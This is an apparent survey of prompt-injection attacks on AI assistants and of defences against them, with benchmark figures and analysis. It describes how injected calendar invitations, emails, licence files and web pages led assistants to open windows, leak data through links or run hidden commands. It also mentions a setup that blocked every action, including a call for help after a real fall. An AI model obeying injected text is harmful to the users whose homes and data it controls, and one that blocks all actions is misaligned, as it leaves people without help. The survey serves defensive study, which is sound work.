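The best F1 scores were 79.3% on snapshots, by Gemini 3 Pro, and 67.6% on sequences, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since half the samples are anomalous, a program that always raised the alarm would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of 66.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved similarly on sequences, raising false alarms on 78.2% of the normal ones.

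GPT-5 did better on snapshots than its F1 of 79.0% suggests. It found 68.9% of the anomalies and raised false alarms on only 5.5% of normal samples. At that rate, an assistant that checked the house hourly would still raise about 1.3 false alarms a day, and most people would soon stop reading them.

Models were also poor at identifying the devices responsible. Zou and colleagues divided the number of devices the model identified correctly by the total number in the model's answer, the answer key or both, so a perfect answer scores 1. The best average was 0.491 for snapshots and 0.365 for sequences. Giving the models a few worked examples raised the average detection F1 on snapshots by 9.8 points to 80.8%, though this test used only 50 samples.

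The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. But the anomalies were simulated faults and mistakes, and many of them contradict something else in the sample, which a careful attacker would avoid. The false entries in Liu and colleagues' experiment agreed with one another, which accounted for much of their success. I expect a model to miss more of those than of the anomalies in *SmartBench*, although nobody seems to have run the two tests together.

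### Speech, television and on-screen text

A voice assistant normally passes the transcript of what it hears to the model as the user's message. If speech from a television reaches the model this way, it ranks above a stranger's calendar invitation, which arrives as a tool result. The transcript also omits much of what a person in the room would use to tell the television from the user, such as the direction of the sound and who was looking at whom.

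*PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that take in video and sound can make this distinction. Two researchers acted out scripted scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. For each of the 17 clips that the benchmark scores, the system receives a possible action, such as turning off a light, and has to carry it out, block it or ask the user.

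Fourteen clips call for no action. In seven, someone is talking, but not to the assistant, and in three, a television or other screen shows something that resembles a command. Three involve false health alarms, such as a yoga pose that looks like a fall, and in the last, two occupants want different things. Only three clips call for action: two genuine commands and a real fall.

| System | Acted wrongly (of 14) | Acted rightly (of 3) | Accuracy |
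|---|---|---|---|
| Always block | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| Simple detectors (annotated, not run) | 14 | 3 | 17.6% |
| Video model | 0 | 0 | 76.5% |
| Video model with a description of the scene | 1 | 0 | 70.6% |
| Video model with a transcript | 4 | 0 | 58.8% |
| Model for video and sound, three prompts | 0 to 1 | 0 | 5.9% to 17.6% |
| Majority vote over three runs | 1 | 0 | 70.6% |
| Three specialist roles | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
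| Text model judging between two others | 1 | 1 | 64.7% |

Accuracy is almost useless here, since a system that does nothing scores 82.4%. The setup with three specialist roles got the same score by blocking all 17 actions, including the call for help after the fall. Zhang and colleagues therefore count wrong actions and missed ones separately. In their written summary, they report at most one wrong action for every model setup, but their results include the four wrong actions made with a transcript, which they attribute to noisy transcripts.

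The sample is very small. A model that carried out 60% of genuine commands would still miss all three of these about once in sixteen attempts:

$$0.4^3 = 0.064$$

Only three of the clips show screen content that an attacker might have planted, so the benchmark tests misunderstandings more than attacks. The models were also fairly small, with 30 billion parameters for the video model and 7 billion for the one with sound. The researchers repeated some runs five times. The video model consistently refused to act, while the model with sound changed its decision between runs on 16 of the 17 clips. That model asked the user in at least 14 of the 17 clips, but this is weak evidence of caution because its answers were so unstable.

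The figures for simple detectors need even more care because the researchers didn't run any detectors. They wrote down what a detector for wake words, body poses or on-screen text would do in each scene. All 17 scenes contain a cue for such a detector, so they recorded it as acting in every one. A real detector would miss some cues and respond to others that aren't there.

Zhang and colleagues argue that detectors and models complement each other. They calculate that a selector that always picked whichever of the two was right would score 94.1%. This is very weak evidence for their claim, since the same selector would score 100% if it chose between a system that always acts and one that never does. No one has built the selector, and building it would require solving the original problem of telling real commands from other speech.

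The more specific proposal for falls is easier to defend. A motion sensor or radar would detect a possible fall, and a model would check the video to rule out yoga. A false alarm from the sensor would then do little harm, but the model could still leave someone on the floor by dismissing a real fall. Every model setup in the test blocked the alarm for the real fall or asked the user about it, so the model should probably not make the final decision about whether to raise the alarm.

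## Marking, filtering and user confirmation

The video model that researchers tested on household scenes never acted on a false command, but it also ignored genuine commands and a real fall. Most defences in use today are less drastic. They leave the stranger's text in the prompt of the model that acts, and try either to make the model less likely to follow it or to catch the action before it happens.

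### Marking text and training models to rank it

The simplest defence is to tell the model which text is untrusted. The harness puts a marker before and after each tool result and adds a standing instruction to treat the text between them as data. *IterInject* (2026) lists this as a common defence, along with repeating the user's request after every tool call so that the attacker's text isn't the last thing the model reads.

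An attacker can forge a fixed marker, as the titles in the calendar study imitated the end of a list. The harness can prevent this by generating a random marker for each request, because the attacker has to write the invitation before the marker exists.

Spotlighting, a technique that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, can also change the text itself. In one version, the harness replaces every space in the item with an unusual character, which marks even a long email throughout. In another, it encodes the item in a form such as Base64, so the text no longer looks like a sentence addressed to the model. Capable models can decode this text, but weaker ones make mistakes. Both versions show the model which text is untrusted, but it can still follow instructions in that text.

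Developers train models to make that decision. They take a user's request $u$ and a tool result $x$, insert an injected instruction $a$ into the result, and set as the target the answer $y^\star$ that the model should give if $a$ weren't there. In simplified form, training reduces

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log P_\theta\left(y^\star \mid u,\; x \oplus a\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\oplus$ for the insertion. The training data also needs examples in which following a lower-ranked text is right, or the model would learn to ignore Anna's request for a signed form.

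Google DeepMind (2025) built an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses. According to SecurityWeek, the system generated injections aimed at sensitive information, and Google used them to train Gemini 2.5 to ignore the injected instruction and answer the original request.

Such training relies on the harness to assign the roles correctly. Even a model that had learned the ranking perfectly would obey a stranger's text if the harness placed it under the system role. It also couldn't use the ranking to tell one tool result from another.

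### Classifiers and link filters

A classifier is a separate model that reads each item first and estimates how likely it is to contain an injected instruction. The harness removes items that score above a threshold. Since hardly any emails contain an injection, even a good classifier mostly flags innocent ones. Suppose one item in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. The chance that a flagged item is malicious is then

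$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 1\%$$

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these defences with its own. The tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated banking, travel, office and chat tasks while some tool results contain injections. The table gives results for two of the three models tested, averaged over three types of attack.

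| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen3-Max | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-4o | Harmless tasks completed, Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 33.2% | 78.4% | 85.6% |
| Markers around tool results | 27.3% | 28.1% | 72.2% | 85.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 18.6% | 29.8% | 84.5% | 87.6% |
| Classifier (DeBERTa) | 9.8% | 17.9% | 41.2% | 54.6% |

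Markers barely helped, and with GPT-4o one type of attack succeeded more often with them (49%) than without (33%). The classifier stopped more attacks but interfered with 61% to 65% of harmless tasks. A task often involves many items, so errors add up. A classifier that wrongly flagged one item in ten would interfere with 65% of ten-item tasks. The classifier, DeBERTa, is a small, publicly available model, so a large company's own classifier may do much better.

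Link filters check the assistant's answer for URLs that could carry data out. The Embrace The Red blog post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes how its author reported this kind of leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft restricted image loading in Bing Chat that May. OpenAI was slow to act but has since published a paper on newer protections.

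A filter that relies on a list of permitted sites fails if one of them stores whatever it receives. In January 2026, Willison described an attack on the email assistant Superhuman AI, which was allowed to load images from Google's document domain. Google Forms is on that domain and saves data sent to it in a web address, so an injected email could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's form. Filtering links and images also leaves other routes open. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an attack that used Gemini's tool for opening web pages to send out the user's saved information and location, without any request for confirmation. Google and Superhuman have since fixed these flaws.

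### Google's layers for Gemini

Google combines most of these defences in Gemini. In June 2025, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) listed five additions to the model's own training:

1. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files. If they find them in some items, Gemini leaves those out, and if they find them in all of them, it gives no answer.
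2. Reminders placed around the content tell the model to stick to the user's task.
3. Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses, and it replaces links that Google's list of dangerous sites identifies as suspicious.
4. Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting calendar events.
5. After blocking an attack, Gemini notifies the user and links to an explanation.

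Google also says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure doesn't measure prompt injections, and an invitation to a "Project catch-up" that contains one may not look like spam, phishing or malware.

Nassi and colleagues note that these defences were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their calendar attacks. Google describes its response in a statement appended to the study. It extended confirmations to risky operations that involve Workspace data, several apps at once or the control of devices, so the assistant should now ask for confirmation before a user's "thanks" opens the window. Google also improved its link detection, deployed a content classifier, and reran the original attacks with many variations.

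Rerunning old attacks is a good way to check a fix, but it doesn't show whether the fix will stop an attack written by someone who has studied it. Miggo's invitation got past Google's detection a few months later, as did SafeBreach's notifications.

Google has since turned the repairs into a routine. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that the company collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports. It generates variants of each attack with a system called Simula, retrains its classifiers on some of them and keeps others for testing. Confirmations, link rules and limits on which tools may follow one another are settings in a central policy engine, which Google can change faster than it can retrain a model. (Such limits are already a form of enforcement outside the model.)

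Gavish writes that training has reduced the success rate of attacks but doesn't give the rate before or after. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it fell from 20% to 10% or from 1% to 0.1%. Google's test attacks also come from the same catalogue as its training attacks, so a good result would mainly show that Gemini resists variants of attacks Google already knows.

### Comparing the action with and without the item

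Besides classifying an item by what it looks like, a system can check whether the assistant would still propose the same action without it. Nassi and colleagues suggest running each session twice, with and without the outside data, and asking the user to confirm whenever the outcomes differ. Taken literally, this would require a confirmation for every question about the calendar, since the answer always depends on calendar data. The comparison therefore has to focus on risky actions.

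Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, do this with probabilities. When the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending or deleting something, their software measures how much each part $X$ of the context $C$ supports the action $Y$:

$$\Delta_X = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

Here $C \setminus X$ is the context without that part. The software divides each result by the length of the action's text, which gives $\bar\Delta_X$, and then compares each tool result $S$ with the user's request $U$. It flags the tool result if

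$$\bar\Delta_S > \bar\Delta_U - \tau$$

With the default $\tau = 0$, it flags any tool result that supports the action more than the user's own request does.

Suppose that, during the morning briefing, the assistant has a 0.8 probability of proposing to open the bedroom window. Without the calendar result, the probability is 0.001, and without the user's request it is 0.7. Leaving out the division by length, which doesn't affect the comparison at $\tau = 0$, the calendar scores $\ln(0.8/0.001) \approx 6.7$ and the user's request $\ln(0.8/0.7) \approx 0.13$. CausalArmor therefore flags the calendar result, and another model removes the instructions from it. CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning the assistant has written since receiving that result, because the assistant may already have accepted the attacker's plan. The assistant then chooses an action again.

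Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities this needs, so CausalArmor gets them from a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. In Kim and colleagues' own AgentDojo tests with Gemini 3 Pro, three types of injection succeeded in 5.1% to 8.9% of cases without a defence and in at most 0.11% with CausalArmor. With CausalArmor, the agent completed 86.6% of harmless tasks, down from 92.8%, and took 22% longer. In DoomArena, a harder test where the attacking model reads the conversation and rewrites the shop's product data in response, CausalArmor cut the attack success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%.

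The paper also gives an upper bound on an attack's chance of success:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) \le T \cdot |\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}| \cdot e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}$$

$T$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}|$ is the number of harmful actions available, $\beta$ is the model's preference for the right action without the suspicious text, and $\gamma$ is the extra margin once the text has been cleaned. With ten steps and five harmful actions, $\beta + \gamma$ must exceed about 8.5 to keep the bound below 1%. The proof assumes that the cleaning works, but an attacker would try to make it fail.

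Removing one item at a time can also miss an instruction that the attacker puts in both an invitation and an email. Removing either leaves the other, so the probability of opening the window might fall only from 0.8 to 0.78. Each item then scores about 0.03, less than the user's 0.13, and CausalArmor flags neither. Kim and colleagues argue that if an attacker splits an instruction into pieces, some passage still has to trigger the action and will stand out. Their tests support this, but the argument would not cover two complete copies. They suggest testing groups of items together in future work and advise against relying on CausalArmor alone.

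AgentSentry compares the proposed actions themselves, so it doesn't need probabilities. After each tool result, it saves the agent's state and carries out up to four dry runs, in which no tool call takes effect:

1. The model proposes an action from the user's request and the original text.
2. A fixed question replaces the user's request. It asks the model whether the text is trying to direct the agent and, if so, to quote the passages and give the action they lead to.
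3. The software deletes the quoted passages, and the model proposes an action for the user's request again.
4. The model answers the fixed question again, now with the cleaned text.

The main score is

$$S^L = \hat p_{\text{original}}(a) - \hat p_{\text{cleaned}}(a)$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that produce the proposed action $a$. AgentSentry raises an alarm if the action disappears with the quoted passages, provided the injected action found in the second run disappears too. It also watches for trends over three tool results and for the later appearance of an action it has already traced to an injection, which helps against delayed triggers. After an alarm, the agent continues with the cleaned text.

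In one test case, the user wants to arrange a lunch, and the description of a calendar event contains instructions to read, forward and delete emails. The agent first looks up a contact and creates the lunch event. AgentSentry allows both steps because the agent would have taken them without those instructions. The agent then proposes to read the unread emails. AgentSentry stops this action because the agent doesn't propose it in the run with the cleaned text.

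With AgentSentry, none of the 949 attacks on each of the three models succeeded. It interfered with only 2% to 5% of harmless tasks, but those tasks took 38 seconds on average instead of 17. In the same experiment, CausalArmor let through 12% to 13% of attacks and interfered with 45% to 66% of harmless tasks, far worse than in Kim and colleagues' own tests. The two teams used different agent models and mostly different attacks. Kim and colleagues were also testing their own method, while the AgentSentry team was testing a rival method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing than either.

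AgentSentry did less well in harder tests. Eleven of 96 longer attacks succeeded, including some with delayed triggers or payloads in memory. Zhang and colleagues also wrote attacks aimed at AgentSentry's mechanism. Nineteen of these worked on an undefended agent, and two still worked with AgentSentry. Both presented a false recipient as ordinary data, so AgentSentry had no instruction to remove. Its comparison can show that an address came from an email, but not that the address is wrong.

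### Attackers who adapt

Designers often test a defence with attacks written before it existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to the defences they were testing. They trained attacking models by trial and error, used the target model's internal gradients, searched automatically for better wordings, and recruited people to try by hand. According to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), these attacks bypassed twelve popular defences and raised success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%.

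SecurityWeek reports that Google had seen something similar with Gemini 2.0, where adaptive attacks succeeded more often against its defences in 16 of 24 cases.

Models have improved since then. Kurakin and colleagues, citing a 2026 Google DeepMind publication, report that by autumn 2026 attacks from the Gray Swan Arena, a public competition in which people try to inject instructions into leading models, succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. These were transferred attacks, which reuse old wordings on a new model. An attacker who can try a new wording after each failure should do better, so this rate is weak evidence about the risk after ten or a hundred attempts.

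Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore built a stronger attacker from teams of AI agents. The agents propose payloads, test them on the target model and see exactly how it responded. They post notes on a shared whiteboard and can look up the best attempts so far. Successful payloads go into a library for later runs.

The test has 100 scenarios, and in each the attacker has a goal that is harmless but irrelevant to the user's request. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the agent record health data with another tool. An attack succeeds only if the agent calls the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended values. The researchers chose harmless goals because a model that would otherwise follow a stranger's instructions may refuse when it recognises that an action is harmful.

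The swarm reliably found working payloads, even against models that had seemed robust in public tests. All the target models became less resistant as the attacking model became more capable, which suggests that a defence tested today may look weaker next year even if it has not changed. The open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash had very little resistance.

These results don't show how often an attack on a Gemini user's home would succeed. The researchers switched off Google's defences around the model, and a model that records irrelevant health data might still refuse to unlock a door. The swarm also received detailed feedback after every attempt, whereas a stranger who sends an invitation usually learns nothing if it fails. But the stranger can get much of that feedback by attacking his own account first, as Nassi and colleagues did.

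### When the attacker can try again

If each malicious item succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ items is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| Success rate per item | 10 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Here $n$ counts only the malicious items the assistant reads. For most people $n$ is probably still small, but an attacker can easily send another invitation.

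None of the 949 attacks against AgentSentry succeeded, so the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 0% to 0.39%. At 0.39%, the same formula gives an attacker with 100 attempts a 32% chance of succeeding at least once.

Independence is a strong assumption. Sending the same invitation a hundred times to the same assistant isn't like rolling a die a hundred times, because a payload that fails once will often fail again. If the success rate $p$ varies between payloads, with an average of $\bar p$, and the attacker keeps using the same one, then

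$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^n\right] \le 1 - (1-\bar p)^n$$

In the extreme case, 1% of payloads always work and the rest never do. A hundred copies of one random payload then have a 1% chance of success, while a hundred different payloads have a 63% chance. Similarly, one payload sent to many users may work on all of their assistants or none.

An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because $p$ rises with every attempt. The defender can learn too, since a user may block the sender after the second strange invitation, or Google may add the payload to its catalogue.

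### What a user needs to see before approving

User confirmation can stop an attack after every other defense has failed, but only if the user understands what they are approving. The harness should therefore show the exact action it will carry out, including the recipient's full address and the complete text of any message. It should take these details from the tool call itself, because if the model writes the confirmation question, the attacker's text may influence its wording.

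SC Media describes an attack on Gemini CLI that could bypass user confirmation. Instructions hidden in a licence file made the assistant propose a command line that began with a harmless text search, which a user would probably have set to "always allow". Further commands, placed after a stretch of blank space, sent potentially sensitive settings to an outside server. Gemini CLI ran the whole line without showing any sign of the later commands. The security company Tracebit reported the flaw in June 2025, and Google fixed it four weeks later.

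The user also needs to know where the proposed action came from. "Open the bedroom window?" sounds reasonable to someone who has just asked the assistant to get the house ready, but they would answer differently if told that the request came from a stranger's invitation. To show the source, the harness has to identify which item led to the action. A comparison like CausalArmor's can estimate this, and provenance labels can record which items were involved.

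Frequent confirmation questions make people less careful. There is little direct evidence on how often users of personal assistants approve requests out of habit, but a simple calculation illustrates the risk. Someone who confirms twenty actions a day and faces one attack a year would see about 7,300 harmless questions for each malicious one. If they read only one question in five and approve the rest, four out of five attacks would get through. This is a reason for assistants to ask rarely, and only about actions that matter.

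Nassi and colleagues recommend asking for confirmation of every tool call an agent makes after its first, so even a simple request to close the blinds and turn up the heating could require several confirmations. They also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, a notice after each action and a way to reverse it. They leave the countdown out of their risk estimates because it puts the burden on users, most of whom aren't security experts. A countdown also doesn't help a user who is out when the window opens, and reversing an action can't undo the disclosure of an email the attacker has already read.

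Voice makes confirmation harder. On a screen, a user can check an unfamiliar address letter by letter, but two addresses that differ by one letter may sound the same. At 150 words a minute, a 300-word email takes two minutes to read aloud, so a voice assistant will tend to summarise it, and the summary may leave out the sentence that matters. A spoken "yes" is also less reliable, because it may come from the television or another person in the room. In SafeBreach's notification attacks, the user did say "yes", but it counted as the answer to a different question from the one they heard. An assistant could move important confirmations to the phone's screen and wait until the user can look at it. A driver would then have to wait until the end of the journey for some actions, which seems acceptable for sending documents but is annoying for opening the garage.

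### Why developers use these defences anyway

Markers and reminders add only a few words to the prompt, and a classifier can be much smaller than the assistant's model. All three work with any source that produces text, including old emails and devices whose makers will never provide information about origin. The assistant can still act on what it reads, so it can change the time of a meeting based on Anna's email. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, repeating the user's request even helped with ordinary work, perhaps because it kept the agent on the task.

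Many real attackers also don't adapt their attacks. The payloads that Forcepoint found on live websites were fixed texts aimed at any agent that read the page. Trained models and classifiers work best against such attacks, and stopping them is worthwhile even if a determined attacker can still get through.

Combining several layers helps, though less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of injections, the model follows 5%, and the user approves 20% of the resulting actions. If these failures are independent, one attack in a thousand succeeds:

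$$0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.001$$

But a payload that sounds like ordinary office work may get past both the classifier and the model for that reason. If the classifier misses every injection that the model would follow, it adds no protection, and the rate is $0.05 \times 0.20$, or 1%. Over a hundred independent attempts, that raises the attacker's chance of at least one success from 9.5% to 63%.

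## Provenance labels on each item

Rewording a payload doesn't help an attacker against a harness that records who wrote each item and bases its rules on that record. For example, a rule that prevents strangers' messages from operating the windows applies to a stranger's calendar invitation regardless of its title.

### What a label contains

A label for a context item $x$ could have six parts:

$$\ell(x) = (p, a, v, t, I, R)$$

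Here $p$ is the provider, $a$ the author, $v$ how the provider verified the author, and $t$ the time at which the harness received the item. $I$ is the item's integrity, meaning how far the item may influence actions. $R$ is its confidentiality, defined as the set of people who may read it. The harness stores the label outside the item's text.

The provider, author, verification and time are facts. Integrity is a decision that the developer or the household makes on the basis of those facts. Suppose a household uses three levels. The user's own words and entries are high, sources that the household has accepted for particular jobs are medium, and everything else is low. The items in the morning briefing might then have these labels:

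| Item | Provider | Author | Verification | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist appointment | Calendar | The user | His account created it | High | The user |
| "Project catch-up" | Calendar | A stranger | Organiser's address only | Low | The user, the stranger |
| Anna's email | Mail | Anna | DMARC passed for her company's domain | Medium | The user, Anna |
| Wind alert | Weather service | A public agency | TLS to the service's server | Medium | Everyone |
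| Bedroom window: open | Home hub | A sensor | Matter certificate | Medium | The household |

The table leaves out the time, which matters mainly for data that quickly goes out of date, such as the state of a window.

The dentist appointment and the stranger's invitation come from the same calendar, so a single label for the whole calendar would be wrong for one of them. A high-integrity label would let the stranger open the window, while a low-integrity label would keep the user's own appointment from triggering even a reminder.

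A single label for a whole item can also be too coarse. In an email, the server sets the arrival time, but the sender writes the subject and body. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, therefore let a tool label any part of a structured result, along with everything nested inside it. A reply from Anna that quotes a supplier has two authors in one field. Unless the harness can reliably separate their text, the whole field should get the supplier's lower integrity label.

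### The propagation rule

An assistant rarely uses an item unchanged. It summarises emails, picks out dates and combines them with other data. Costa and colleagues carry labels through these steps with a rule from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s. If $z$ is derived from $x$ and $y$, then

$$I(z) = \min\{I(x), I(y)\}, \qquad R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

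A derived value takes the lowest integrity and the highest confidentiality of its inputs, which here means the smallest set of readers. A summary of Anna's email and the stranger's invitation therefore has low integrity, and only the user may read it. The low-integrity mark that passes from the invitation to the summary is called taint.

The harness can't reliably determine which parts of a prompt influenced the model's answer, so it gives the answer the combined label of everything in the prompt. A single low-integrity item taints every tool call the model proposes after that item enters the prompt.

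Before each call, the harness checks the label of the decision to make the call and the label of each argument. A policy sets the minimum integrity for each of these. If the tool sends data $d$ to a set of recipients $Q$, the harness can also require that all of them may read it:

$$Q \subseteq R(d)$$

### Two tool calls in the morning briefing

If the harness put all five items into the prompt, the invitation would taint even the sensible decision to close the bedroom window before the gusts. The harness avoids this by replacing the invitation's title and description with variable names. The model sees an event at 14:00 whose title is in variable 1. It can put that variable in the user's briefing without reading the title.

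The model reads the wind alert and proposes to close the window. Later, it opens the variables to find out what the "Project catch-up" is about, and the payload makes it propose an email containing the day's appointments to an outside address. The harness checks the two calls as follows:

| Tool call | Part | Source | Integrity | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the window | Decision | User's request, alert, window state | Medium | Medium | Passes |
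| | Device: bedroom window | Home hub | Medium | Medium | Passes |
| | Position: closed | Alert | Medium | Medium | Passes |
| Send the email | Decision | Prompt including the invitation | Low | Medium | Fails |
| | Recipient | Invitation | Low | High | Fails |
| | Text | Dentist appointment, Anna's email, invitation | Low | Low | Passes on integrity, fails on readers |

The command to close the window goes to the home's own hub, so nobody learns anything new. The email's text has the readers

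$$\{\text{user}\} \cap \{\text{user, Anna}\} \cap \{\text{user, stranger}\} = \{\text{user}\}$$

and the outside address isn't among them. Any one of the three failures is enough to block the email. A command from the invitation to open the window would fail too, because the decision would have low integrity.

A user may want to send private data to someone who isn't a permitted reader, for example by asking the assistant to send his appointments to his sister. A policy can still allow the call, as long as the decision to send and the recipient come from the user and not from a tainted prompt.

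### CaMeL and FIDES

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds to this design ordinary software that tracks where each value came from. For example, if the user says, "Put the meeting from Anna's latest email in my calendar," the software records that the meeting details came from that email.

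1. A planner, the model that decides what to do, receives only this request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the meeting's details and creates an event.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches Anna's email and stores it in a variable, which the planner never sees.
3. A quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools, extracts the date, time and place in a fixed format.
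4. The interpreter records that these values came from Anna's email and who may read them. It checks this record against a policy before it creates the event.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's mail, the program won't do so because it has no line that forwards mail. The quarantined model may still extract the wrong time, because the attacker's text can influence its answer.

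The fixed program is also CaMeL's main limitation. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that the plan can't depend on what a tool returns. If a user asks the assistant to read his emails and deal with whatever needs doing, nobody can write the plan in advance, because the steps depend on what is in the emails.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose each step after seeing the results so far. It hides a field in a variable only if the field's label would lower the integrity of the prompt or restrict its readers. In the tests, it hid fields based on integrity alone. The planner can open a variable, but doing so taints the prompt and restricts later tool calls.

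FIDES can also put a narrow question to a quarantined model. If the user wants an event created whenever one of three emails asks for a meeting, the planner needs only a yes or no to decide what to do next. The quarantined model then extracts the details into another variable, and the planner passes that variable to the calendar tool unread. An answer chosen from $n$ options carries at most

$$\log_2 n \text{ bits}$$

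so a yes or no carries one bit, which leaves no room for a sentence of instructions. FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, and a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted email where it would reject free text. An attacker can still turn a "no" into a "yes", so the policy has to allow for an unwanted meeting in the calendar.

### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentSentry and CausalArmor tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark whose chat tasks take place in a simulated Slack. The original *AgentDojo* (2024) had 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, a number that has since grown to more than 900. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains how a test works. The benchmark places the payload where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as an email's body. After the agent finishes, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether,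 for example, money has moved.

In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent without label checks. With FIDES's checks off, 21 succeeded, because the planner could open any variable and carry on. With the checks on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks. AgentDojo's scoring counted three, but they reclassified these after looking at each one, because the harness had blocked the harmful call or the attack had only changed some text or caused an action that the policy allowed.

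The protection reduced the number of harmless tasks that the agent completed:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Label checks, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The averages give each environment equal weight. Hiding untrusted fields recovered some of the lost tasks, and using a better model recovered more. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

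Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The labels therefore already covered every place where an attack could appear in the test, which makes the zero less impressive. A company that labels a real mailbox has no list of the fields attackers will use. It would have to work out for every field of every tool whether an outsider could write to it, and one mistake could let an attack through.

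*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for CaMeL with newer models and compares it with the paper's own system, also called PACE. The attack figures below are for the type of attack that worked best on each system.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | Harmless tasks completed, Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
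| None | 48.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 62.6% | 75.7% | 73.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.3% | 28.1% | 36.1% | 35.1% | 60.0% | 57.0% |
| PACE | 0% | 5.1% | 8.1% | 59.7% | 75.3% | 72.1% |

About a third of attacks got past CaMeL with two of the models, which is odd because an email can't change CaMeL's plan. This may be partly because of the policies the PACE team chose or how it connected CaMeL to these models, so the figures are weak evidence of how well CaMeL works when its own designers set it up.

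The results for FIDES are even harder to reconcile on WASP, another benchmark, which tests agents that browse simulated websites containing injected instructions. The PACE team found that attacks on FIDES succeeded 24% to 40% of the time, more often than on an agent with no defence. Kolluri and colleagues, who also work at Microsoft, blocked every attack with a planner built on FIDES, and they write that FIDES itself performs similarly. They had first marked all user-written text on the websites as untrusted. If the PACE team's set-up lacked equivalent labels, FIDES would have had little information for blocking attacks, which might explain the difference.

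### Four systems from 2026

ARGUS, AGATE, PACE and CONTINUITY all check tool calls against some record of where data came from, but they attach that record to different things.

| System | What it labels | When it checks | Does a model do the checking? | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGUS | Passages of text, as benign or anomalous | On arrival, then before calls that change something | Yes | 1.24 times the tokens |
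| AGATE | Text fragments and file paths from registered sources | Before the harness carries out a call | No | Denials in 6 of 11 harmless scenarios |
| PACE | Each argument of a tool call | Immediately before the call | No | At most 2.9 percentage points fewer completed tasks |
| CONTINUITY | Each field, with signatures for every handover | Before issuing a permit, then again before the action | No | About 7 milliseconds per action |

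*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng et al., 2026) uses a small model to divide each new item into passages and mark as anomalous any that conflict with the task or make a claim that nothing earlier supports. When the agent proposes an action, ARGUS traces each of the action's arguments back to the passages behind it. It permits the action only if benign passages are enough to justify it and the action stays within the user's request. The labels depend on what a passage contains and how it fits the task, so they are closer to a classifier's output than to a record of who wrote the passage.

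To test ARGUS, Weng and colleagues wrote 40 tasks in which the user leaves out something the agent has to look up, such as the amount of the latest bill. They paired each task with eight kinds of attack suited to its subject. ARGUS cut the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8% (12 of 320 cases), while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 92.5% to 87.5%. Without GPT-4o-mini, the model that labels passages, 25% of the attacks succeeded, so nearly all of the protection depends on that model judging an attacker's text correctly.

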